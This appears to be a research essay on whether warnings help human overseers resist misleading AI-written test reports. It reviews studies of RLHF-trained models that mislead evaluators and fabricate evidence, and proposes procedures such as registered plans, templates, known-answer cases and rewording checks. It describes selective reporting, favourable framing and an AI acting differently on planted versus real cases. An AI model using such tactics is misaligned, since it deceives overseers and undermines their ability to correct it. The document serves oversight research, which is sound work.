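An adviser that chooses its own wording may also learn which wording persuades people. Most experiments on warnings don't test this, because they give warned and unwarned people the same disease problem or one-sided legal argument. Some of the chatbots adapted to the person they were talking to, but only within a single conversation. A model trained on overseers' verdicts adapts over many thousands of reports, because training reinforces whatever the overseers approved. If those overseers have all read a warning, the model ends up writing reports that persuade warned overseers, whether or not it has anything like an intention to mislead them.

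### Advisers who know about the warning

Human advisers sometimes respond to a warning by slanting their advice further. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), a study of conflict-of-interest disclosures, which are forewarnings that name the adviser's motive. In their experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators earned more for accurately guessing the value of a jar of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

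Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For some of these advisers, the estimator saw this incentive disclosed in a note in large bold type under the advice.

| Average across six jars | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
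| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators moved somewhat further from the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, and their errors grew.

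The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right. This was an accident, because people tend to underestimate the value of a jar of coins and the exaggerated advice offset that on average. Individual guesses missed by more than before, so someone who checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the disclosure had removed the bias.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses, which people judged more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated by $31,351 when their conflict of interest was not disclosed and by $51,562 when it was. This time, estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew of the conflict, but their estimates were still about $8,400 higher than without disclosure (a difference that could be due to chance),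 and they earned about a third less per house.

Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect listeners to apply, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows of the conflict. A language model can learn to exaggerate without either motive, because training will favour exaggerated reports if those are the ones that warned overseers still approve.

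A direct replication of the house-price experiment reproduced the main finding about advisers. It found that disclosure had little or no effect on recipients' estimates, but across the two studies together, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure. Other experiments have had different results. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found deceptive advice and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. The advisers in that study didn't expect decision makers to react strongly to disclosure, so they had little reason to compensate.

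Disclosure has made advice more honest in experiments where advisers could build a reputation, where recipients could punish them, or where professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In some, advisers gave a figure outside a narrow range that they knew contained the true value. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but how easily dishonesty can be identified matters for oversight. If a log shows 388 passes out of 400, it can expose an AI that reports 400 passes, but an AI that reports "97% passed" rather than "3% failed" has made no false statement, so there may be nothing to punish.

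Expert recipients did not do noticeably better. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 838 reviewers at a medical journal, who assessed 1,480 manuscripts. Some reviewers of each manuscript received its authors' declarations of financial interests and others did not. Where authors had declared a conflict, the informed reviewers gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5 and the uninformed ones 2.85. The informed reviewers were slightly more lenient, though the difference could be chance. Reviewers believed that they could correct for conflicts once they knew about them, but their scores show no sign of a correction. Some of the manuscripts may not have needed one, since authors with a financial interest can still do sound research.

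### Models trained on approval

A model can become more misleading during training even if nobody rewards it for misleading people. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. The reward imitated human judgement. For the questions, it came from models trained to predict people's ratings. For the programs, it came from passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

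People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators approved 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. For wrong answers, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

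The evaluators worked at least as hard on programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. They also knew that their job was to find out whether the output was correct, which is itself a mild warning. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from training for approval, not from training in general.

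These were small models by today's standards, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. Later studies found related patterns in other settings. *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that accounted for simulated consequences. People were marginally more satisfied with the first model initially, but the second served them better once they learned how their choices had turned out. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), optimising models to please simulated customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

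The most relevant follow-up varied how hard the listener was to persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had language models act as prosecutors in historical London trials and rewarded them for raising a juror's belief in guilt. The juror, another AI, started out either neutral, with a 50% belief in guilt, or stubborn, with 10%. One model included fabricated evidence in 73% of trials after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. The number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six.

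A warning also makes a listener harder to persuade, so training an AI on the verdicts of warned overseers might have a similar effect. This is an extrapolation, because the juror was not a person and its stubbornness came from its starting belief, not from a warning about the prosecutor. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications as false as training went on, so not all of the fabrications came from something like deceit.

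### How far selection can offset a warning

Suppose an AI can describe the same test results in many ways, and each description raises or lowers the overseer's verdict from the one she would reach on the facts alone. Suppose also that these shifts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. If the AI picked a description at random, it would not shift her verdict on average. If it can predict her reactions, it can pick whichever of n descriptions raises her verdict most, and the expected shift is then the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution.

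| Descriptions to choose from | Expected shift without a warning | Expected shift if a warning halves every effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.58s |
| 20 | 1.87s | 0.93s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 1.25s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 1.62s |

The best of 100 descriptions moves a warned overseer by 1.25s, more than the best of 5 moves an unwarned one (1.16s). The warning still helps in every row below the first. But if a developer introduced a warning along with a model that was better at choosing its words, the verdicts could become more slanted.

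The table also shows that selection has diminishing returns. An AI that was choosing from 5 descriptions needs about 60 to cancel the warning, while one that was choosing from 100 needs about two million. An effective warning could therefore hold up well against blind trial and error, but training is more directed and may find persuasive wording with far fewer attempts.

All of this assumes the AI predicts the overseer's reactions perfectly. If its predictions correlate with her actual reactions at 0.5, every figure in the table halves. Models trained on many people's verdicts may predict the average overseer well but a particular one poorly.

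The calculation also overstates the warning's benefit by assuming that it weakens all descriptions equally. Suppose instead that the warning removes the effect of half the descriptions and leaves the other half unchanged. In an experiment with randomly chosen messages, this warning would also halve the average effect. But an AI with 100 descriptions could choose from the 50 that still work, the best of which moves her by 2.25s, so the warning would reduce the AI's influence by only about 10%.

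This depends on the AI having learned from warned people. If a company adds a warning only after training, the model's behaviour is still adapted to unwarned overseers, and the warning might work about as well as it did in experiments. That advantage would last until the company trained the next model on the warned overseers' verdicts.

Approval usually depends on quality as well as presentation, and here selection can work in the overseer's favour. Let q be the standard deviation of the differences in quality that she can actually see, and let m be the expected maximum from the table for s = 1. If quality and presentation vary independently, and the AI picks whichever report will earn the highest score, then

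expected gain in quality = m × q² ÷ √(q² + s²)

expected shift from presentation = m × s² ÷ √(q² + s²).

With 100 candidates, q = 10 points and s = 5, selection raises quality by 22.4 points and adds 5.6 points of slant. If a warning halves s, selection raises quality by 24.3 points and adds only 1.5 points of slant, a reduction in slant of almost three-quarters. This happens because the warning makes presentation worth less, so the AI gains more by improving the work. But if the overseer can see almost no differences in quality, so that q = 1, selection adds 12.3 points of slant without the warning and 5.8 with it, while quality rises by less than a point either way. The experiment by Wen and colleagues looks more like the second case.

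### Errors that survive review

The same selection acts on research that AI systems do for human reviewers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next generation of AI is safe to use. They are concerned with whether the next model is *scheming*, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that the plan could fail even if the research agents are not scheming themselves.

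Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear test of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Agents trained on people's approval will still make mistakes on these tasks, mostly ones that people miss. For example, if a draft contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. Training then discourages the kinds of error that reviewers caught, so later drafts look cleaner but may contain just as many subtle errors.

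A warning to read more carefully might raise both detection rates, but the remaining errors would still be the ones careful readers miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, produce more work than people can review closely, and may eventually rely on arguments people cannot follow. They acknowledge that many of current models' errors are still fairly easy to catch.

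Even a set of papers without errors can mislead. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all rest on the same unproved theory of how models behave. Suppose a reviewer starts at 50% and each paper, taken alone, doubles the odds that the model is safe. If she treats the papers as independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1, and she puts the risk at about 0.1%. But suppose she should still give the shared theory a 20% chance of being wrong after reading them. If it is wrong, the papers are not evidence either way and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then about 10%, a hundred times her estimate.

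Warning the overseer that the papers may be slanted wouldn't correct this, because each could be worded fairly. She needs to know what they have in common. Debate may not reveal this either. Bowkis and colleagues think existing protocols have no good way to combine uncertain, related pieces of evidence, a separate problem from debate's difficulty with obfuscated arguments.

This argument is about future systems, and its weakest step may be the assumption that reviewers will accept the evidence as presented. Reviewers who know that AI-written research is unreliable could give all of it less weight, though they would then learn little from good research. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, raise the same concern about human advisers who give good advice but must disclose a conflict, and call the loss a "disclosure penalty".

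### Limits on the optimiser

Optimisation does not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 835 people to read texts from models at different stages of training, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change (d = 0.30), but further training on which of two arguments people had found more persuasive added almost nothing (d = 0.03). The researchers used one small model and a fixed set of earlier ratings, so the result is weak evidence about a large model that keeps learning from its own overseers.

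Inaccuracy may not explain why a model is persuasive, either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 29.7% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16.0% on average. But when the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Wei and colleagues also found that some honest strategies, including logical argument, were associated with large changes in the juror's belief. Optimisation can therefore make an honest system more persuasive too.

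Concealment can also make a system less persuasive. In the book-choice experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted the books openly, but only 40.7% did when it hid its intent. If a warning forces a slanted system to be less obvious, it may reduce the system's influence even when the overseer detects nothing.

Developers can also penalise misleading reports directly. When Wei and colleagues subtracted points for each misleading or coercive strategy, the models used less than half as many and were less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. Training increased the smaller model's effect on the stubborn juror by about 75% without the penalty, but by only 27% with it.

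However, the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, and distortion is the greater danger in a test report. The penalty also relied on an AI auditor, which could check whether a claim had any basis because every trial came with a fixed list of evidence. An overseer who has only the AI's summary has no such list to check claims against.

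## Procedures that change what the overseer sees

A developer can give the overseer such a list, or control what she sees before she reads the AI's summary. Other measures try to change how she thinks about the evidence without changing the evidence itself. A bare warning does this too, but these measures give her more to do.

### Making the overseer argue with herself

Warning people about bias doesn't show them how to reduce it. In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared a similar request with a specific method. People assessed new evidence on social issues in one experiment and tested their impressions of someone's personality in the other. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to consider the opposite of what they believed, or saw materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments,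 considering the opposite corrected judgments more than the instruction to be fair did.

An overseer who reads "97% of tests passed" could consider the opposite by asking what she would expect to find in the test log if the change were faulty. This helps if she then checks the log, but it may only make her less sure. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* gives two possible reasons why considering the opposite reduces bias. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may feel uncertain and choose an answer near the middle. Suppose two reports each lead her to give a score of 90, but one change deserves 90 and the other 50. If considering the opposite lowers both scores to 70, her worst error falls from 40 points to 20, but she still can't tell the two changes apart.

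Results outside Lord's experiments are mixed. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes an experiment on choosing suppliers in which the method lowered some inflated ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and left others unchanged. The review *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019) found one study of the method, which reported no effect on decisions.

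A related method, listing advantages and disadvantages, has been tested on framing itself. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 students three hypothetical choices between medical treatments. Wording affected two of the three choices when students simply chose, but neither of those two when students first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that explaining a choice gave no such protection, perhaps because students can base an explanation on the survival rate alone, while listing disadvantages makes them think about deaths too. Each group had only about 50 students, so the result needs a larger replication.

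An overseer's list of disadvantages still can't include the bad results of a test suite that the AI left out.

### Training with feedback

Training takes longer than a warning and can show people their own mistakes. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave people either a half-hour video or a computer game that took about an hour. Both explained three biases and suggested ways to reduce them. The game also led players to make biased decisions, showed them how biased their answers had been and gave them practice problems.

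In the first of two experiments, players' bias scores fell by 46% immediately and were still 35% lower two months later. The reductions for people who watched the video were 19% and 20%. Yet viewers were better at recognising the biases immediately after training, averaging 69 on a 100-point test compared with 59 for players. The second experiment, on three other biases, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Knowing about a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, and a warning provides only the knowledge.

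Neither experiment included an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once. The six biases did not include framing, though they did include anchoring, which warnings have done little to reduce.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first game affected a later decision when nobody mentioned bias. In a business case based on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, 290 graduate students in Paris each decided whether a motor-racing team should race in cold weather. The right answer was to withdraw, because the engine would almost certainly fail. To see this, students had to compare two charts drawn to different scales, one of races with engine failures and one of races without.

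Among students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. The original article reports this as a 29% reduction, but the publisher's abstract reports 19%, which matches these percentages.

The students had signed up for training sessions on different dates, so who trained before the case was not strictly random. However, the difference was at least as large among those who trained within three days before or after it. A bigger problem for oversight is that withdrawing was the right choice for every student, so a game that merely made them more cautious would have produced the same improvement. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the result, but only a second case, in which racing was the right choice, could show whether the students had become better at telling when to race and when to withdraw.

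Evidence from other training is modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found an average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations across 41 studies, but rated the risk of bias as high or unclear in every study it reviewed. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that followed people for at least two weeks. Only one experiment in those studies covered framing, and only one study tested decisions outside the training setting.

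Experienced professionals may also benefit from training. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, trained more than half of one European country's national risk analysts for about 40 minutes. The analysts' confirmation bias fell about as much as that of master's students, though the researchers measured it immediately afterwards and had no untrained group for comparison. For framing, lessons in statistics may be more useful than lessons about bias. Borracci, Arribalzaga and colleagues, in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, taught students and hospital residents about effect size, probability and sampling.

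More than half of the trained students in Paris still chose to race. A single chart of every race, with temperature on one axis, would have shown all of them the decisive comparison.

### Changing how results appear

The simplest change to a report is to state the total number of cases, but wording can sway people even when they have that number. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013) found this with 60 senior British police officers in *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*. The officers read about an imaginary technique for identifying dangerous terror suspects. One version said the technique had correctly identified 91 in 100 suspects who went on to commit an attack, and the other said it had failed to identify 9 in 100. Each officer saw both versions, a week apart, with the results attributed to different countries.

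Any officer could have subtracted 9 from 100 to get the other figure, but only 43% of those who read the numbers made the same recommendation both times. Other officers saw an *icon array*, a grid of 100 circles with the suspects the technique had missed marked in colour. Of these officers, 90% made the same recommendation both times.

A report can also give both frames, such as "388 passed and 12 failed". Garcia-Retamero and Dhami tried this in a pilot study with 64 students. Students who read the favourable number first rated the technique's accuracy at 3.40 out of 5, and those who read the unfavourable number first rated it at 3.01. Giving both numbers had replaced a wording effect with an order effect. The researchers found no reliable difference among students who saw icon arrays, but with about 16 students per condition they could have missed one.

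The police experiment measured the consistency of officers' recommendations, not their accuracy. Neither message included the number of harmless suspects the technique had wrongly identified as dangerous, and a technique that flagged everybody would have caught every attacker. The icon array did not supply this number either, yet officers who saw it were more confident in their recommendations than those who read numbers (5.7 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). A clear picture of selected evidence could therefore make an overseer more confident without giving her better reason to be. A grid of 400 test results would also hide how serious each failure is, because one that destroys saved files looks the same as one that misaligns a button.

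A fixed template partly addresses this by requiring the same figures in every report, including the total, the number of failures and a description of each. The AI can no longer choose the frame that suits a particular result, but whoever designs the template chooses a frame for all of them. Morewedge and colleagues give an example from fuel economy. Improving a car from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves more fuel than improving one from 34 to 50, which people see more easily when the figures are in gallons per 100 miles. Similarly, if the previous software version failed 6 of the 400 tests and the new one fails 12, the change can be reported as a fall in the pass rate from 98.5% to 97% or as a doubling of failures. A template with room for only one of these figures will influence every verdict in the same direction.

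### Who chooses the evidence

A layout can't show results that the AI doesn't supply. To prevent selective reporting, a developer could register a test plan before anyone knows the results. The plan would specify which suites the AI will run, how many times, and which failures rule out approval. A separate system would record every run. The overseer could compare the record with the plan and see if the AI had run twenty suites and reported three.

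Registration stops the AI from choosing which results to report, but an AI that writes the plan can still fill it with tests that any change would pass. It can also try tests privately and register only the ones that went well, unless the separate system records those trials too. A person or another AI could write the plan instead, but might not know where the change is likely to fail.

The overseer can also choose for herself which results to read. In the earlier example, if she reads three of the twenty suites at random and all three are favourable, the chance that the change is safe is 77%, compared with 50.1% when the AI picks them.

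However, random samples often miss rare problems. Suppose 40 of the 388 passing tests are empty, meaning they would pass whatever the software did. If she reads 20 passing tests at random, she has an 89% chance of finding at least one empty test. If only 4 of the 388 are empty, her chance is 19%. She also needs to sample from a complete list, because if the AI has already trimmed the list, a random sample will reflect any bias the trimming introduced.

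### What forensic examiners don't see

Forensic science has already had to choose between relying on examiners' self-control and limiting what they see. In a survey published by Jeff Kukucka and his colleagues in 2017, many forensic examiners believed they could control bias by willpower, but experiments give little support to this belief. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias.

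Some laboratories therefore withhold information that examiners don't need. Information they do need can also mislead them, because an examiner who has studied a suspect's fingerprint may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Linear sequential unmasking* controls the order in which examiners see the information they need. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner first studies only the print from the scene and records its distinctive features. She then sees the suspect's print and must document any change to her first analysis.

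The FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this was partly a response to official findings about circular reasoning in the case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that covers other kinds of evidence and starts with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias the expert.

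Stewart and Kukucka applied the same thinking to facial recognition. They asked 149 people to compare a photograph of a robber with three faces that a program had supposedly found, and randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People thought the face with the highest score looked most like the robber (4.21 on a seven-point scale, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the others), but the scores did not affect which face they identified. In a second task, randomly assigned biographical details did affect whom people identified. Of those who identified someone, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, when an even split would have been 33%. The two tasks used different faces, so this doesn't prove that biographical details influence people more than confidence scores do.

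They recommend hiding such scores until the examiner has recorded a judgment, and documenting any later change. They did not test this remedy, and they acknowledge that it might not prevent bias. It would, however, show where the scores may have influenced the examiner. If an overseer approved 50 of 100 software changes after reading only the logs, and 68 after reading the AI's summaries, a second reviewer could examine the verdicts that the overseer had reversed.

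Critics of blinding object that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a model by William Thompson in which irrelevant context lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match, which markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person. The critics' objection is stronger in AI oversight because the AI's explanation may be highly relevant. For example, it might correctly attribute a failure to a broken test rather than to the software. The overseer should therefore still receive the explanation, but later.

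The bigger difficulty is that an overseer, unlike a fingerprint examiner looking at a fingerprint, may not be able to read the code or the log without the AI's help. If her first judgment is a guess, recording it gives her very little protection. She might also defend the guess out of pride, much as the more thoughtful students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study stood by their first answers. For work far beyond her ability, she needs a second AI to explain the log, and controlling the order in which she sees the evidence protects her only from the first AI's framing.

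### Testing the verdicts

A developer also needs to find out whether these procedures improve the overseer's verdicts. One way is to slip *known-answer cases* into her queue, such as a change with a planted fault and a flattering summary. The queue should also include sound changes, because otherwise she could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

Stewart and Kukucka propose something similar for facial recognition. A list of possible matches could include people who were already dead when the crime occurred, so that choosing one would reveal an error. Without such faces, nobody can tell when an examiner has picked the wrong person.

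Known-answer cases may also help with attention. AISI is concerned that auditors will struggle to stay alert for rare failures when nearly all the work they see is fine. Planted faults make failures less rare, and overseers can learn from them how they are doing. But measuring an overseer's rate of wrong approvals precisely takes many cases. If she wrongly approves 12 of 20 planted faults, her true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 69%.

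The developer can plant only faults that someone knows how to recognise. Reviewers can score highly on those and still all miss the subtle errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear. An AI that writes the summaries for both planted and real cases could also behave differently in each if it can tell them apart.

A rewording check can detect the influence of wording even when nobody knows the right answer. A separate system rewrites the AI's summary from the same facts, and one overseer judges the original while another judges the rewrite. Because two overseers may disagree by chance, the developer also has to give some pairs identical reports and measure how often their verdicts differ. If verdicts on reworded reports differ more often than this baseline would explain, the wording is influencing them. For example, if pairs disagree on 15% of identical reports and 25% of reworded ones, wording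 probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of the disagreement.

Scalable oversight protocols depend on *stability*, which means that small changes in the input shouldn't produce drastically different results. AISI thinks it may not be possible to prove that a protocol is stable, and it wants experiments that make small changes and observe the effect on people. In its research agenda, AISI lists this as an open question on which it knows of no earlier work. Rewording a report is one such change. The police experiment in effect tested the stability of a single judgment, and 57% of officers changed their recommendation when they read numbers, compared with 10% when they saw icon arrays. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a whole debate or consultancy.

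An overseer's verdict can stay the same across rewordings and still be wrong. If the original summary leaves out 17 test suites, every rewritten version will leave them out too. The rewording system may also be slanted. If its developer trained it on human approval, it may write "97% passed" for the same reason the first AI does, and the two versions will then agree because both are favourable. Instructing it to write one version that leads with the passes and another that leads with the failures would make the check more reliable.

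A developer could go further and show overseers only rewritten summaries. Training on their verdicts would then do little to reward the first AI's choice of words, though it could still reward its choice of facts. Overseers would also lose any information conveyed by an honest AI's framing. Sher and McKenzie showed that an honest speaker's choice of frame can carry such information.

### The 400 tests, step by step

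Suppose the AI intends to write, "97% of tests passed, and most of the failures predate this change." Both statements are true. Of the 12 failures, 9 also occurred in the previous version, 2 concern how dates appear on screen, and 1 destroys saved files.

1. Before the AI runs any tests, the developer registers the plan, which rules out approval if the change causes any loss of users' data. A system that the AI can't edit records every run.

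2. That system fills in a template with the total of 400, the 388 passes and the 12 failures. It adds a grid of all 400 results, lists the failures in random order and marks the 9 that occurred before.

3. The overseer reads all 12 failures. If she read only three at random, she would have a one in four chance of seeing the one that destroys files. She also reads 20 of the passing tests at random, lists reasons for and against approval, and records a provisional verdict. Here she would reject the change.

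4. She then reads the AI's explanation. It might argue that the files disappear only on a simulated disk that no customer uses. If she can confirm this from the log, she should approve the change after all. She records the new verdict and the evidence that changed her mind.

5. For some changes, a second overseer follows the same steps with a reworded explanation. Other changes in the queue are known-answer cases.

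Each step leaves a different opening for a misleading presentation.

| Procedure | What it removes or reveals | Where the influence can move |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan and independent record | Removes the option of reporting only the best runs | The choice of tests |
| Template and grid | Removes most one-sided wording and missing totals | The template's units and categories |
| Overseer chooses what to read | Removes the AI's choice of trivial examples | The names and descriptions of the tests, if the AI wrote them |
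| Explanation comes after a provisional verdict | Removes its effect on her first impression | The explanation, which now has the last word |
| Reworded explanation | Reveals how far wording affects verdicts | The rewording system |
| Known-answer cases | Reveal wrong approvals and wrong rejections | The developer's choice of faults to plant |

Most of these openings are easier to monitor than the original one. A developer can examine one template closely, whereas the AI writes a new summary for every change. But nobody has tested the combination, and the parts may interfere with each other. For instance, an overseer who trusts the template might read the failures less carefully.

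The procedure is also slow. At two minutes a test, reading 32 tests takes more than an hour, and overseers already have more work than they can review. A developer could apply it to every change that might do serious harm and to a random 5% of the rest, chosen after the AI has submitted its work. If an AI misled overseers about 50 of these other changes, the chance that none of them would be selected is 8%, though each one would still have a 95% chance of not being selected.

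### Where a warning still helps

A warning is most useful in step 4, just above the AI's explanation. It could read, "Check any claim that a failure is harmless against the log." Like Enke's hint about the hidden numbers, it would remind the overseer of something specific when she could act on it. The warning should also come after her provisional verdict, because the early agreement that Wood and Quinn found could otherwise bias the judgment that step 3 is meant to protect.

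Overseers may also need a warning before they will accept the procedure. An examiner who relies on willpower to avoid bias sees little point in working blind, and an overseer who believes she can see through a flattering summary will resent an hour of extra reading. A warning based on her own results on the known-answer cases would be harder to dismiss than a general statement about human bias.

When the overseer has only a summary, a warning can at least give her a reason to ask for the log before she approves the change.
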